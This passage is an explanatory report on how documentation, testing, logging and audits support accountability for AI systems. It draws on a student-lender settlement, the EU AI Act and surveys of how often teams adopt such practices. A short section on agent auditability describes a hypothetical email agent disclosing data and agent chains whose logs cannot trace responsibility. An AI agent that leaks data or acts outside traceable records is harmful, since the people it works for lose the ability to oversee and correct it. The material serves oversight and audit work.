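# Software engineering practices for accountable AI systems: what guidance recommends and what the evidence shows

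## What is an accountable AI system, and what can engineers do about it?

An AI system is accountable when a person or organisation has to explain and justify what it did to a body that can judge the explanation and impose consequences. The idea comes from moral philosophy and public administration. Software engineering has taken it up through practitioner guidance, which consists of catalogues, standards, company rules and official frameworks for engineering teams. The main instructions in much of this guidance are to document the system, test it, log what it does and open it to audit. A practice may be recommended but followed by few teams, and following it may not change what happens to the people the system affects.

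### A refused loan

When a graduate applies to refinance a student loan, the lender may use a model to score the application. If the score is too low, the lender sends a refusal letter that gives a reason. Earnest Operations, an American student lender, agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million to settle a case about lending of this kind, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The settlement agreement, the Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, sets out the allegations in detail. Earnest denies them, and the case did not go to trial.

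The applicant needs the true reason, in terms specific enough to correct a mistake or contest the decision. US law requires lenders to give one. The Attorney General alleges that Earnest employees who declined an application by hand chose the reason from a drop-down menu, which at times omitted educational variables that the models used, such as the loan default rate at the applicant's college. When it did, employees picked another reason from the list. When Earnest used a model to generate the reasons, it sometimes produced none, and the file went to an employee who could not see why the scoring model had declined the application.

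Europe has clearer guidance on what a good answer would contain. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises a ruling on a case in which a phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that such a person must be able to understand which of their personal data were used in the decision and how, and that giving them only the algorithm would not be enough. It suggested telling them how far different data would have changed the result.

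A regulator has to look across many applicants, because no single letter can show that a model treats groups differently. Massachusetts alleged that the college default rate, which Earnest used in its refinancing model until September 2017, penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones, and that Earnest never tested its models for such effects. Lawyers use the term disparate impact when a rule that looks neutral harms one group more than others. A regulator's power to act on disparate impact depends on the law in force at the time. The law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) describes a federal rule, in effect since 21 July 2026, under which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act no longer supports claims of disparate impact. The Massachusetts case also rested on the state's consumer protection law.

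An engineer investigating what went wrong needs traceability, the ability to follow an outcome back to the data, code, model version, decisions and people behind it. That requires records of human decisions as well as the model. Until 2018, according to the allegations, Earnest's underwriters could override the model on both approval and price, and the company had no practice for recording when they did. An engineer who reran the old model on an old application might therefore get a different result from the one the applicant received and be unable to tell why.

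### Who answers, and to whom

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens proposed this definition for the study of European government, and writers on algorithms have since borrowed it. People often use "accountable" more loosely, to mean little more than well-behaved, which makes it hard to establish whether anyone is accountable.

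This excludes much of what is called accountability. A company that publishes a report for no particular audience is being transparent, but Bovens treats transparency only as a precondition for accountability, since no specific forum has to examine the report. Answering questions voluntarily also falls short, because the company has no obligation to answer. Consequences must be possible, though the forum need not impose them itself. Bovens preferred "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman who cannot punish anyone may still be very effective at getting people redress.

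In the loan case, the lender is the actor. The Attorney General is a forum with real powers, who investigated, alleged violations, and obtained money and changes in practice. The applicant is a much weaker forum, who can ask for reasons but depends on what the letter contains. The engineer mostly supplies the material for the lender's answers.

In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) object to the popular phrase "accountable algorithms" because it shifts responsibility from developers, owners and operators to technology that cannot bear it. "Accountable AI system" is harmless shorthand as long as it means a system whose makers and operators a forum can hold to account.

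In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum named four barriers to holding people accountable for computer systems in general: many people contribute to the work, developers excuse errors as inevitable "bugs", people blame the computer, and software companies own their products while disclaiming liability for them. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, find that all four remain and that machine learning has made at least two of them worse. One group frames the problem and picks the data, another chooses the type of model, and others train it, compare versions and monitor it in use. They may start with a model trained by another company, which is itself the work of many people.

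Blaming bugs has also become a more plausible excuse. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%. Its specification allows for some wrong answers, so the developers can attribute any missed cancer to the expected error rate, even if carelessness caused it. Cooper and colleagues still consider tracing harm through reused components a technical problem that people can address, so engineers can help.

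### Accountability, auditability and audit

People need evidence to answer for a system, and engineers largely decide what evidence exists. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a company's AI agent (a program in which a language model takes actions by calling other software) that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. Someone then has to establish what happened, whether it broke the company's policy and who was responsible.

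Nian and colleagues define accountability as the ability to reach those findings of responsibility. A system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence for an outsider to check what it did, and auditing means reconstructing and judging its conduct from that evidence. Their definition of accountability is narrower than Bovens's because it leaves out the forum's power to act on a finding of responsibility.

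Auditability also differs from explainability. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define it as the capacity for systematic, independent evaluation, whether or not anyone can explain the system's inner workings. A lender that can't explain why a complex model weighs two variables as it does may still be able to show an outsider which version ran, what inputs it received and what its test results were. Verma and colleagues include the traceability of data and decisions among the conditions for auditability.

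An audit is a systematic check of a system, or of how its makers built it, against stated claims, rules or standards. Writers disagree about who may carry one out. Verma and colleagues define audits as independent but also allow for internal ones, which outsiders tend to distrust. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, suggests that "evaluation" or "assurance" is a better word when a product team checks its own product. For engineers who hope an audit will be enough, his most important point is that an audit produces information that some forum still has to understand and act on.

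Nian and colleagues go further and argue that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This follows almost directly from their own definitions. It is less certain under Bovens's definition, because a forum can treat missing evidence as a fault in itself. In the Austrian credit case, a national court found that Dun & Bradstreet, the firm that ran the check, had broken data protection law, at least by failing to give sufficient reasons why it could not supply the information. The court therefore held the firm accountable despite the missing information. But such a ruling does not establish whether the credit check was any good, so an unauditable system weakens accountability even where it does not eliminate it.

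### Accountable is not the same as trustworthy

A trustworthy system does what people rely on it to do, within acceptable limits of harm. Official definitions of trustworthiness tend to include accountability. Verma and colleagues recount that the European Commission's expert group listed it in 2019 as one of seven requirements for trustworthy AI. Under that definition, an unaccountable system is automatically untrustworthy, and no experiment could show otherwise. Researchers therefore have to define accountability and trustworthiness separately to find out whether accountability practices improve systems.

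An AI system can be accountable without being trustworthy. Suppose a lender keeps every model version, records every score and reports to its regulator each year, but its model still turns down many people who would have repaid. The regulator can find the fault, trace it to the people who approved the model and fine the company, but the system remains untrustworthy until somebody fixes it.

Nian and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which a "perfectly aligned" model, one that reliably acts as it should, still can't be audited because the system around it is badly instrumented. For example, an email agent that never disclosed anything it shouldn't would be trustworthy even if it kept no usable record. But if a customer wrongly accused it of a leak, the company would have no evidence to offer, and the customer would have no good reason to believe the denial. The agent would lack warranted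 trust, meaning trust for which the person relying on the system has good reasons. Whether teams could build such an agent without the recommended practices is disputed.

### Why ordinary software practice does not carry over whole

Machine learning teams need established software engineering practices such as version control, code review, automated tests and issue tracking. But these practices were designed for programs whose behaviour is written in the code.

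In an ordinary program a programmer writes the rule and a colleague can read it. In machine learning the developers supply examples and an objective, a measure of how far the outputs are from what they want, and a training procedure adjusts the model's numerical parameters to reduce the gap. Reading the training code reveals little about the rule that comes out. The Attorney General alleges that Earnest built its model for new student loans, in whole or in part, to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions, which she calls arbitrary. The code for such a model could be flawless and the model would faithfully copy the arbitrariness. (Learning is not the only culprit. The refinancing model began as a scorecard with variables and weights that people had picked by hand, and the college default rate was one of them.)

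A patch to ordinary software usually changes one part, which the team then retests, but retraining can change all of a model's parameters together. Adding a few months of applications or correcting one column of the data may therefore shift the scores of applicants unrelated to the change. Teams have to version their data as carefully as their code and retest the whole model after each update.

The same input also does not always give the same output. Training usually involves random choices, so two runs on identical data can yield different models, and language models commonly choose their words partly at random. One passed test therefore proves little about the next attempt, and engineers have to think in failure rates. They cannot demand a rate of zero. Cooper and colleagues note that a model that scores 100% usually raises suspicion that it has fitted its training data too closely. A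 team can, however, state beforehand which error rate it will accept, and for whom, so that a forum can hold it to that commitment.

Agents add a different difficulty because much of what they do happens in software that belongs to someone else. Nian and colleagues describe one agent that hands a task to a second, which invokes an outside developer's "skill" (an add-on that packages instructions or code), which in turn calls an external service and gets back sensitive data. The log records the second agent's call but not who began the task or how the skill was selected, so responsibility can't be traced past that call. Nian and colleagues also scanned six well-known open-source agent projects, using software they had developed themselves, and reported 617 security findings, 64% of them about tools that accept unchecked input from the language model. Security flaws are only a rough proxy for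 missing evidence, but a record of what a tool did is less useful when the tool could have been given almost any input.

### Four families of practice, two kinds of evidence

Guidance recommends practices that address each of these difficulties. Documentation records a system's purpose, the data and choices that went into it, and its limits. Testing measures how the system behaves on chosen cases before and after release. Logging keeps an audit trail, the time-ordered record of what the system did and who or what authorised it. Audits check the system, or how its makers built it, against their claims or the rules.

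The Earnest settlement calls for all of them. The company must keep an inventory of its underwriting models, with the training data, parameters, dates of use and test results for each. It must run fair-lending tests every year and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from staff. For every application, it must record the inputs, the model's prediction and how the company used it. It must also review its own compliance, correct any problems it finds, report to the Attorney General and give her the raw data if she asks.

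The EU's AI Act requires risk management, technical documentation and logs for high-risk systems. But the first high-risk rules apply only from December 2027, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026.

These practices produce two kinds of evidence. Process evidence covers how a system was developed, including the reviews held, records kept and tests performed. Outcome evidence covers how the system behaves in use and what harm or benefit results. For example, if a lender runs a fairness test, the fact that it ran the test is process evidence, while the approval rates of Black and White applicants over the following year are outcome evidence.

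Process evidence is available early, while a team can still change the design, and it can point to the cause of a problem. But a team can easily have a process on paper that it doesn't follow. Earnest's policy was that its compliance officer should receive written certification that any new lending criterion met the company's fair-lending rules. According to the allegations, the officer never received one. If so, the procedure would have looked sound to an auditor who asked for the policy but not the certificates.

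Outcome evidence is harder to fake but takes longer to arrive, and it also has gaps. The settlement requires Earnest to keep the default and delinquency history of each loan that it approved and the borrower accepted. Refused applicants have no loans to repay, so the lender's own repayment records will show which approvals were mistakes but not whether it was a mistake to refuse anyone, including the graduate who wanted to know why.

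## What does practitioner guidance tell engineers to do?

Massachusetts required these practices of one lender after an investigation, but the people who write guidance hope engineers will adopt them from the start. Much of their advice first appeared in company blogs, slide decks and white papers, and researchers have since gathered it into catalogues. *Adoption and Effects of Software Engineering Best Practices in Machine Learning* (Serban, van der Blom and colleagues, 2020) lists 29 practices for teams whose software includes machine learning. *Practices for Engineering Trustworthy Machine Learning Applications* (Serban, van der Blom and colleagues, 2021) adds 14 more, mostly on ethics and robustness.

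*Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, reviewed 159 studies that proposed concrete methods. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) is a larger collection of "patterns", or reusable solutions to recurring problems. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of technology companies, academics and civil society groups, published the *ABOUT ML Reference Document*, which concentrates on documentation.

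The best-known American framework, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is more general. AI Era's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)* lists its four functions. "Govern" means assigning responsibility for AI risks, "map" means identifying them in context, "measure" means assessing them, and "manage" means responding to them. None of these guides is binding, but the EU's AI Act turns much of the same advice into law.

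### Requirements and data

In their 2022 review, Lu and colleagues found that teams usually either omit requirements for responsible AI or state them as broad objectives. The researchers advise engineers to consult the people whose data the system uses and the people it affects, as well as the business, and to write verifiable requirements. For example, instead of requiring that "the model must be fair", which is too vague to check, a lender could set a maximum gap between groups' approval rates at the same credit score.

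Lu and colleagues treat privacy, safety and fairness as qualities of the whole system, like reliability, which designers already know how to plan for, but they treat accountability as a function that somebody has to build. This function must trace and identify the people responsible for each phase of the system's life cycle and for its outcomes. A lender could use it to look up which underwriter overrode the model on a particular loan.

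Serban and colleagues advise teams to agree on an objective before training begins and to express it in a metric that is easy to measure and understand. Some aims will conflict, for example when the less biased of two models is also less accurate. The 2021 catalogue therefore calls for teams to have an established process for settling trade-offs, including whether to use machine learning at all. By the end of this stage, the team should have written down the objective, the chosen metric and the reasons for each trade-off. Partnership on AI warns that teams that wait to write this information down may permanently lose some of it.

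Under this guidance, engineers first check data from outside sources for obvious errors and confirm that the model's inputs are complete, balanced and well distributed. They clean and merge data with reusable scripts, which also serve as a record of what they did. Data labelers follow a controlled process. The team also describes where the data came from and how it was selected and processed, often in a datasheet, a document that answers questions about how a dataset was made, what it contains and how it should be used.

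The 2021 additions include testing the training data for social bias and keeping discriminatory attributes, such as race, out of the model. Removing such attributes would not have caught the disputed variable in the Earnest case, a college's loan default rate, because it is not itself a discriminatory attribute. A team can find out whether such a variable disadvantages a group only by comparing results across groups, which Serban and colleagues also recommend. This requires knowing or estimating who belongs to which group.

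*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July, lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. They must restrict and document access, and delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

### Training and testing

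Serban and colleagues cite seven sources for versioning the data, model, configuration and training scripts, the most for any practice in their catalogue. The team links each trained model to the exact data, code and settings that produced it. An engineer can then retrieve the model that scored a disputed application and find out what data it was trained on. Some of the source documents recommended only that models be traceable, while others specified versioning as the way to achieve this. Serban and colleagues list versioning as the practice and treat traceability as its effect.

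They also recommend that colleagues review training scripts and that every feature, or input variable, have an owner and a documented rationale. For a contested feature such as the college default rate, an investigator could use that record to find out who owns the feature and why it was included. They advise teams to remove features they no longer use. The 2021 catalogue also recommends interpretable models, whose workings people can follow, wherever the task allows.

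Testing covers the code, the model and the assembled system. For the code, Serban and colleagues recommend two standard software engineering practices. Automated regression tests check after each change that what used to work still does, and static analysis inspects code without running it. They also recommend testing the code that computes features, since a mistake there gives wrong inputs to an otherwise sound model.

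Partnership on AI advises developers to choose metrics that suit the model's use and to report them separately for different groups. It also advises them to explain how they built the test set and checked for overfitting, which happens when a model fits its training examples too closely to do well on new ones. It recommends disclosing known flaws in the test data, because omitting them can make users overconfident.

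Models that pass their own tests can still fail when combined, so Partnership on AI also recommends testing how their errors interact. In the 2021 catalogue, security testing covers both conventional penetration tests and the model's robustness. The records consist of the test results and enough detail about the data and method for someone else to judge them.

### Release, operation and incidents

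Serban and colleagues list several ways to limit the damage a new model can do. In a shadow deployment, the new model runs on live inputs alongside the old one, but nobody acts on the new model's outputs. Engineers compare the two before switching over. If the new model then causes problems, an automatic rollback restores the old one. The comparison and the deployment history become part of the record.

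The 2021 catalogue also calls for a risk assessment, a third-party audit, notice to users that the system uses machine learning, and explanations of its decisions. Partnership on AI recommends an internal audit of documentation before publication to catch mistakes. In its example, a team writes that a system keeps no logs, unaware that another team upstream does keep them.

Once the system is in use, the main record is a log of each prediction with the model's version and the input data. The appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends that they also record timestamps, expected outputs and user changes, note when performance breaches its limits, and define who may read the logs.

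Guidance also tells engineers to monitor the deployed model and record updates. Partnership on AI suggests documenting what triggers an update, who is responsible for it, how long a model should stay in use and whether older versions remain available. It also recommends a fallback plan in case the person responsible leaves.

There is less guidance on incidents. Rollbacks, logs and safe channels for raising concerns help when something goes wrong, but none of the 43 practices in the two catalogues is a procedure for investigating a failure. The CSIRO roadmap partly addresses this. In it, Lu and colleagues call for extensive reports on failures and near misses, with a "why-because" analysis, an accident investigation method that traces an event back to its causes. Partnership on AI's working definition of an incident likewise includes events that could have caused harm but did not.

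Guidance also covers AI agents poorly. CSIRO's search for patterns ended in July 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The US government began its first programme on standards for AI agents in February 2026, according to AI Era, and NIST's main framework was still at version 1.0 that April. Engineers who build agents have to take advice about logging single predictions and adapt it to chains of actions, some of which happen in other companies' software.

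### What the EU has made law

The AI Act places its main engineering duties on providers of high-risk systems. A provider is a company that develops or commissions a system and markets it under its own name. High-risk systems are either those used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment, education, law enforcement and, as the National Law Review notes, credit assessment, or those in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

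Providers must draw up technical documentation that shows how the system complies and lets authorities assess it. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents, which include the system's purpose and version, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, and the origin, selection, labelling and cleaning of the training data. The provider must state the expected accuracy for specific groups and any unintended outcomes it can foresee. The people responsible must date and sign every test report.

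The Act's record-keeping rule requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs should help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer (the organisation using the system) monitor its operation.

The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. Providers of other systems, such as credit-scoring models, have to decide which events serve the three purposes.

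The third duty is to have a quality management system, with written policies, procedures and instructions for the whole operation. The European Commission's *Article 17* lists 13 things it must cover. The provider must test the AI system before, during and after development, at stated intervals. It also needs procedures for managing data, keeping records and reporting serious incidents, and an "accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of management and staff. Banks and other financial institutions can meet most of these requirements by following the internal governance rules in EU financial law, but they must still follow the Act's rules on risk management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting.

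The table compares the records that the guides recommend with their nearest equivalents in these three duties.

| Stage | Record that the guides recommend | Nearest duty in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Objective, metric and reasons for trade-offs | Purpose, design choices and trade-offs in the technical documentation |
| Data | Datasheet, data checks and cleaning scripts | Description of the data's origin, selection, labelling and cleaning |
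| Training | Matching versions of data, code, settings and model | System version, its relation to earlier versions, and development methods |
| Testing | Results for separate groups, with the method | Metrics, test logs and signed, dated reports |
| Release | Risk assessment, model comparison and deployment history | Risk management and a declaration of conformity |
| Operation | Predictions with model version and input | Automatic event logs and a monitoring plan |
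| Incident | Report on the failure and its causes | Procedure for reporting serious incidents |

None of the three duties applies yet. The rules for Annex III uses were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards and national authorities that companies needed were late. The July amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the rules apply from 2 August 2028.

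Systems already on sale may be exempt for longer. Under the amendment, a provider that has lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, until it significantly changes the design. If a provider retrains its model every few months, whether the model stays exempt will depend largely on which changes count as significant.

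The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, have applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, confirms that the July amendment did not suspend them. A company that trains a large language model therefore has to document it now, even though a recruitment tool built on that model doesn't have to meet the high-risk rules until December 2027.

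Companies preparing for the later dates can consult more detailed guides. The *Quality management system guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, includes a self-assessment questionnaire. A draft European standard, prEN 18286, turns the quality management duty into controls that companies can implement and audit, according to *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* from the law firm CMS. Once the EU adopts the standard and cites it in its Official Journal, authorities will presume that a provider who follows it complies with the requirements it covers.

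### Where the guides differ

Serban and colleagues, Partnership on AI and the EU's lawmakers agree that developers should describe their data, report test results for separate groups and keep monitoring after release. The guides differ on who approves the work, who can see the records and which systems need them.

In the 2020 catalogue, approval mostly stays within the team. Colleagues review each other's scripts, and each feature has an owner. The CSIRO roadmap places approval higher in the organisation, with an ethics committee, contracts that define each role's obligations, and responsible-AI terms in the chief executive's performance review. It also recommends independent external audits. The strictest form of approval is the "building code" in Lu and colleagues' pattern catalogue, which requires an assessment authority to approve a system before anyone can sell it.

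For Annex III uses, the AI Act currently gives outside assessment bodies a role only for biometric systems, so the provider of a credit-scoring model will assess its own compliance. Companies can also seek certification against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. The certificate covers how a company manages AI and does not certify how a particular model behaves. A regulator can use the signature on a test report to identify whom to question, but the signature does not create the outside forum that accountability requires in Bovens's sense.

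Partnership on AI favours publishing documentation but lists several reasons not to. Publishing the dataset behind a medical imaging system would violate patients' privacy, and details of a system's weaknesses could help attackers. Partnership on AI argues that even unpublished documents improve communication between teams and give employees a chance to raise ethical objections.

The AI Act's technical documentation goes to authorities and assessment bodies rather than to the public. The CSIRO roadmap suggests publishing scientific findings and giving stakeholders or authorised third parties full access to a project's materials. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal would gain little from documents that only a regulator can read, unless the regulator takes up the case.

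Serban and colleagues concluded that the practices in their 2020 catalogue suit any machine learning application, largely regardless of the type of data. The catalogue does not grade the practices by risk, so a team that recommends films gets the same list as a team that scores loan applications. Lu and colleagues, by contrast, advise tailoring risk checklists to the application and its level of automation.

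The AI Act sets a clearer limit by applying the three duties only to high-risk systems. A provider who decides that a system in an Annex III field poses no significant risk must document that judgement before selling it, and authorities can ask for the documentation.

The Act also adjusts its duties to company size, which has little to do with risk. Smaller providers may use a simplified form for their technical documentation and a quality management system proportionate to their size. According to *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)*, a guide by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the concession extends to companies with up to 749 staff that stay within certain financial limits. A company of that size could sell a scoring model that affects millions of people. The Act still requires smaller providers to keep the rigour and level of protection needed for compliance, so the concession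 should reduce their paperwork more than the other work compliance requires.

### What the advice rests on

The catalogues describe their sources fairly openly. For the 2020 list, Serban and colleagues ran 64 search queries, selected 43 articles for initial review and kept 21 documents, which they combined with earlier research. Most writing on the subject was "grey literature", such as blogs and white papers published outside academic channels. They warn that this literature "does not contain strong empirical evidence to support its claims". They used it because academic coverage was incomplete and because practitioners may have different views from scientists about what works.

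About half of the 29 practices come from older software engineering. Serban and colleagues classify six as traditional and nine as adaptations, leaving 14 new to machine learning. They added the six traditional ones themselves, after the search, because they considered them "challenging, yet essential in software development". These practices have a long record in ordinary software, which is a reason to expect them to help, but a weaker one for systems that learn their behaviour from data.

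The 14 later practices rest more heavily on official consensus. Serban and colleagues derived them from 13 articles and reports, and for eight of the 14 they cite the guidelines of the European Commission's expert group. The recommendation to have an application audited has two sources, those guidelines and a report on verifying developers' claims. Serban and colleagues then map each practice to the requirements in the same guidelines, placing audits under "accountability". This mapping confirms that audits match the expert group's requirements, but it cannot show that they make systems safer or fairer.

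CSIRO's pattern catalogue draws on a broader base of 205 academic and 69 grey-literature items. Lu and colleagues included only items that presented a solution or a tool, but did not require evidence that it worked. Each entry lists benefits, drawbacks and "known uses". A known use shows that an organisation has tried the pattern, which helps a team judge whether it is practical, but it doesn't show what the results were.

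Partnership on AI describes its document as a synthesis of research and earlier transparency projects. The document's sample questions about testing come from 2018 proposals by Arnold and colleagues and by Mitchell and colleagues. Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, which are short documents on a model's uses and limits. Partnership on AI says it believes documentation is "an especially simple and accessible approach to transparency", but cautions that "transparency on its own is not sufficient to ensure positive outcomes".

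The guides draw on one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Partnership on AI had already noticed governments adopting ideas from documentation research, and the AI Act's annex now calls for information about training data in the form of "datasheets". When a catalogue, a coalition and a law all recommend the same document, they may have taken the idea from a shared source without independently confirming its value.

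Serban and colleagues also tried to measure the practices' effects. Their 2021 survey asked about effects, but they reported only early results on adoption. For the 2020 catalogue, they surveyed 313 practitioners about the practices their teams followed and about results such as traceability and software quality. Statistical models accurately predicted the reported results from the reported practices. But the same people reported both at the same time, and teams were not randomly assigned to practices. Good management, more time or better engineers, for example, could lead a team both to version its data and to produce traceable models. The results were also the respondents' own perceptions, so the survey offers no evidence about outcomes for the people the models affect.

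## Do teams follow the guidance?

Companies follow more of the guidance than they did before 2023, but the people who do the work still report too little time, training and support. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) draws this conclusion from 161 peer-reviewed studies of people who build AI systems in industry. "Responsible AI" covers fairness, privacy, transparency and safety as well as accountability, but much of it consists of documentation, testing and internal review.

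The reviewers, five of whom work at Microsoft, began with 45 papers they already knew. They then searched databases in computer science and other fields and followed citations until they found nothing new. The search ended in August 2025. Two reviewers annotated the papers, and the group identified the common themes.

Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only two ran controlled experiments. The evidence is therefore mostly what practitioners told researchers. Interviews are useful for identifying the obstacles practitioners face, but they are a poor measure of how common a practice is. The interview studies averaged 27 participants, and people who care about responsible AI are probably more likely to volunteer.

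The sample also leaves out much of the world, and only nine papers had participants from Asia. Deng and colleagues give the share of papers with American participants as about 80% in one passage and 38% in another, so the actual share is unclear. Most of the studies concern predictive models rather than generative AI, and Deng and colleagues call for research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

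### What became more formal

In many studies from before 2023, participants had never tested a system for fairness. Those who had were often reacting to a public incident or acting on their own initiative, and some developers found bias "by happenstance". Documentation was often missing, so colleagues could not explain why a team had chosen a feature or a metric.

Later studies describe specialised jobs, compulsory checklists, internal audits and in-house procedures for fairness testing. Some companies keep databases of user-reported failures. In a few cases, good documentation counts towards an employee's performance targets, whereas earlier it depended on somebody caring enough to write it.

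Some of this change may be due to differences in who was interviewed. Early and late studies rarely covered the same people. One 2025 study found dedicated fairness-testing pipelines, but it interviewed specialists in AI fairness, the people most likely to have them. A study by Vaast avoids this problem because it covered the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners saw a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously, although that is a change in attitude and not necessarily in what teams do.

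Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos (2025) write in *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* that most industry efforts on fairness still rely on checklists and team discussions. They cite earlier research for this claim and did not measure it themselves.

Formal practices can lack substance even in regulated industries. In the few studies Deng and colleagues found of finance, human resources and healthcare, companies often officially required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. Earnest's compliance officer allegedly never received the certificates that company policy required, which would fit this pattern.

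### Time, staff and skill

More than 120 of the 161 papers describe weak organisational support. Companies assign engineers to product work first, and the people responsible for fairness or privacy have to work within the product team's budget and deadlines. In studies from 2024 and 2025, practitioners said short deadlines limited them to superficial bias checks. Managers often resisted when the work would cost money or delay a launch.

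Lack of knowledge is about as common a complaint, and it can make a practice useless even when a team follows it. In one 2022 study, participants tried to remove bias by deleting sex from the data, which leaves in other variables that stand in for it. A 2023 study found that practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they picked to justify the model. Both groups could truthfully record that they had addressed fairness, so an auditor who saw only that record would learn little.

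The guidance is partly to blame, since more than 100 papers report that it is too abstract to apply. In a 2024 survey of over 1,000 senior executives in the US and Europe, Bughin found that organisations struggled to use large technology companies' published guidelines, largely because the guidelines don't correspond to particular stages of development.

Startups find it harder to follow the guidance than large technology companies do. In a 2021 study by Crockett and colleagues, people at small businesses and startups recognised that they should check their models for bias, but the pressure to keep their businesses alive made this hard to do. Large companies are more likely to have a dedicated team for this work. This evidence comes mainly from interviews, so it explains why startups might do less but doesn't show how much less.

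Practitioners have found that the prospect of regulation helps them win resources from management. They may therefore have lost one of their better arguments when the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027. Deng and colleagues also warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company sets up committees and paperwork that satisfy a regulator but leave its decisions unchanged.

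### Which practices teams adopted

The most detailed figures on the adoption of individual practices come from the 2020 survey by Serban and colleagues, which accompanied their catalogue of 29 practices. They received 350 valid responses and kept 313 after removing people who were not on machine learning teams or had skipped too many questions. Respondents said whether their team followed each practice "not at all", "partially", "mostly" or "completely".

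To rank the practices, the researchers calculated the percentage of respondents who answered "completely", at least "mostly" and at least "partially" for each one. They ranked the practices on each percentage and averaged the three ranks. For example, 10% of respondents had completely adopted basic checks on data from outside sources, 34% had at least mostly adopted them and 66% had at least partially adopted them, which put the practice 22nd.

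| Practice | Adoption rank, out of 29 |
|---|---|
| Express the training objective in a clear metric | 1 |
| Share the objective within the team | 2 |
| Version data, model, settings and training scripts | 3 |
| Monitor deployed models | 12 |
| Check that input data is complete and balanced | 18 |
| Log predictions with model version and input | 19 |
| Have colleagues review training scripts | 20 |
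| Enforce fairness and privacy | 21 |
| Run automated regression tests | 27 |
| Remove unused features | 28 |
| Give each feature an owner and a documented rationale | 29 |

Teams were best at what they needed to do to train a good model, and worse at keeping the records someone else would need to question that model later. Serban and colleagues observe that the least adopted practices generally take more effort and knowledge.

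Teams seldom followed even the popular kinds of practice completely. For practices designed specifically for machine learning, an average of 17% of respondents answered "completely" and 50% answered at least "mostly". The figures were slightly lower for traditional software practices and lowest, at 11% and 42%, for practices adapted from traditional ones.

Larger teams reported more adoption than smaller ones. Technology companies reported more than other companies, governments or research labs, and North American respondents reported more than those elsewhere. Teams working with tabular data (rows and columns, which lenders typically use) were more likely to have fully adopted fairness and privacy practices than teams working with text or images.

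The true rates in 2020 were probably lower. Serban and colleagues recruited respondents through social media, machine learning meetups, their own contacts and the people who wrote the publications behind the catalogue. People who hear about a best-practices survey through these channels and answer it are likely to know more about the practices than the average developer.

In 2021, Serban and colleagues reported early results for their 14 additional practices on trustworthiness. Most respondents had adopted these only partially or not at all. Adoption was lowest for security, then risk assessment, then third-party audits. It was somewhat higher for explaining results to users and providing safe channels for raising concerns, which the researchers thought might reflect more mature legislation. But only 42 people gave complete answers, and they were all describing their own teams, so the order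 is a rough indication at most.

These figures are old, and more recent surveys mostly cover other topics. Deng and colleagues cite three surveys from 2024 as evidence of progress. In one, a larger share of respondents considered fairness important than in a 2019 survey, although the samples and designs differed. The other two found broad agreement that companies had responsible AI policies. But a company can have such a policy even if its engineers don't log predictions, so there is no obvious newer version of the 2020 ranking.

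### Why reported effects do not establish cause

Serban and colleagues also asked whether the practices worked, looking at four effects: traceability, software quality, agility (how quickly a team can experiment and deploy) and team effectiveness (how well different specialists work together). For traceability, respondents rated how easily their team could trace a production model's outcomes to its configuration and input data.

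Before analysing the answers, the researchers chose the practices they expected to produce each effect. For traceability, they picked reusable data scripts, shared datasets, versioning, logged predictions and a shared list of tasks. They then fitted a linear regression to predict the traceability score from how fully a team had adopted each practice. It accounted for 75% of the variation in the scores.

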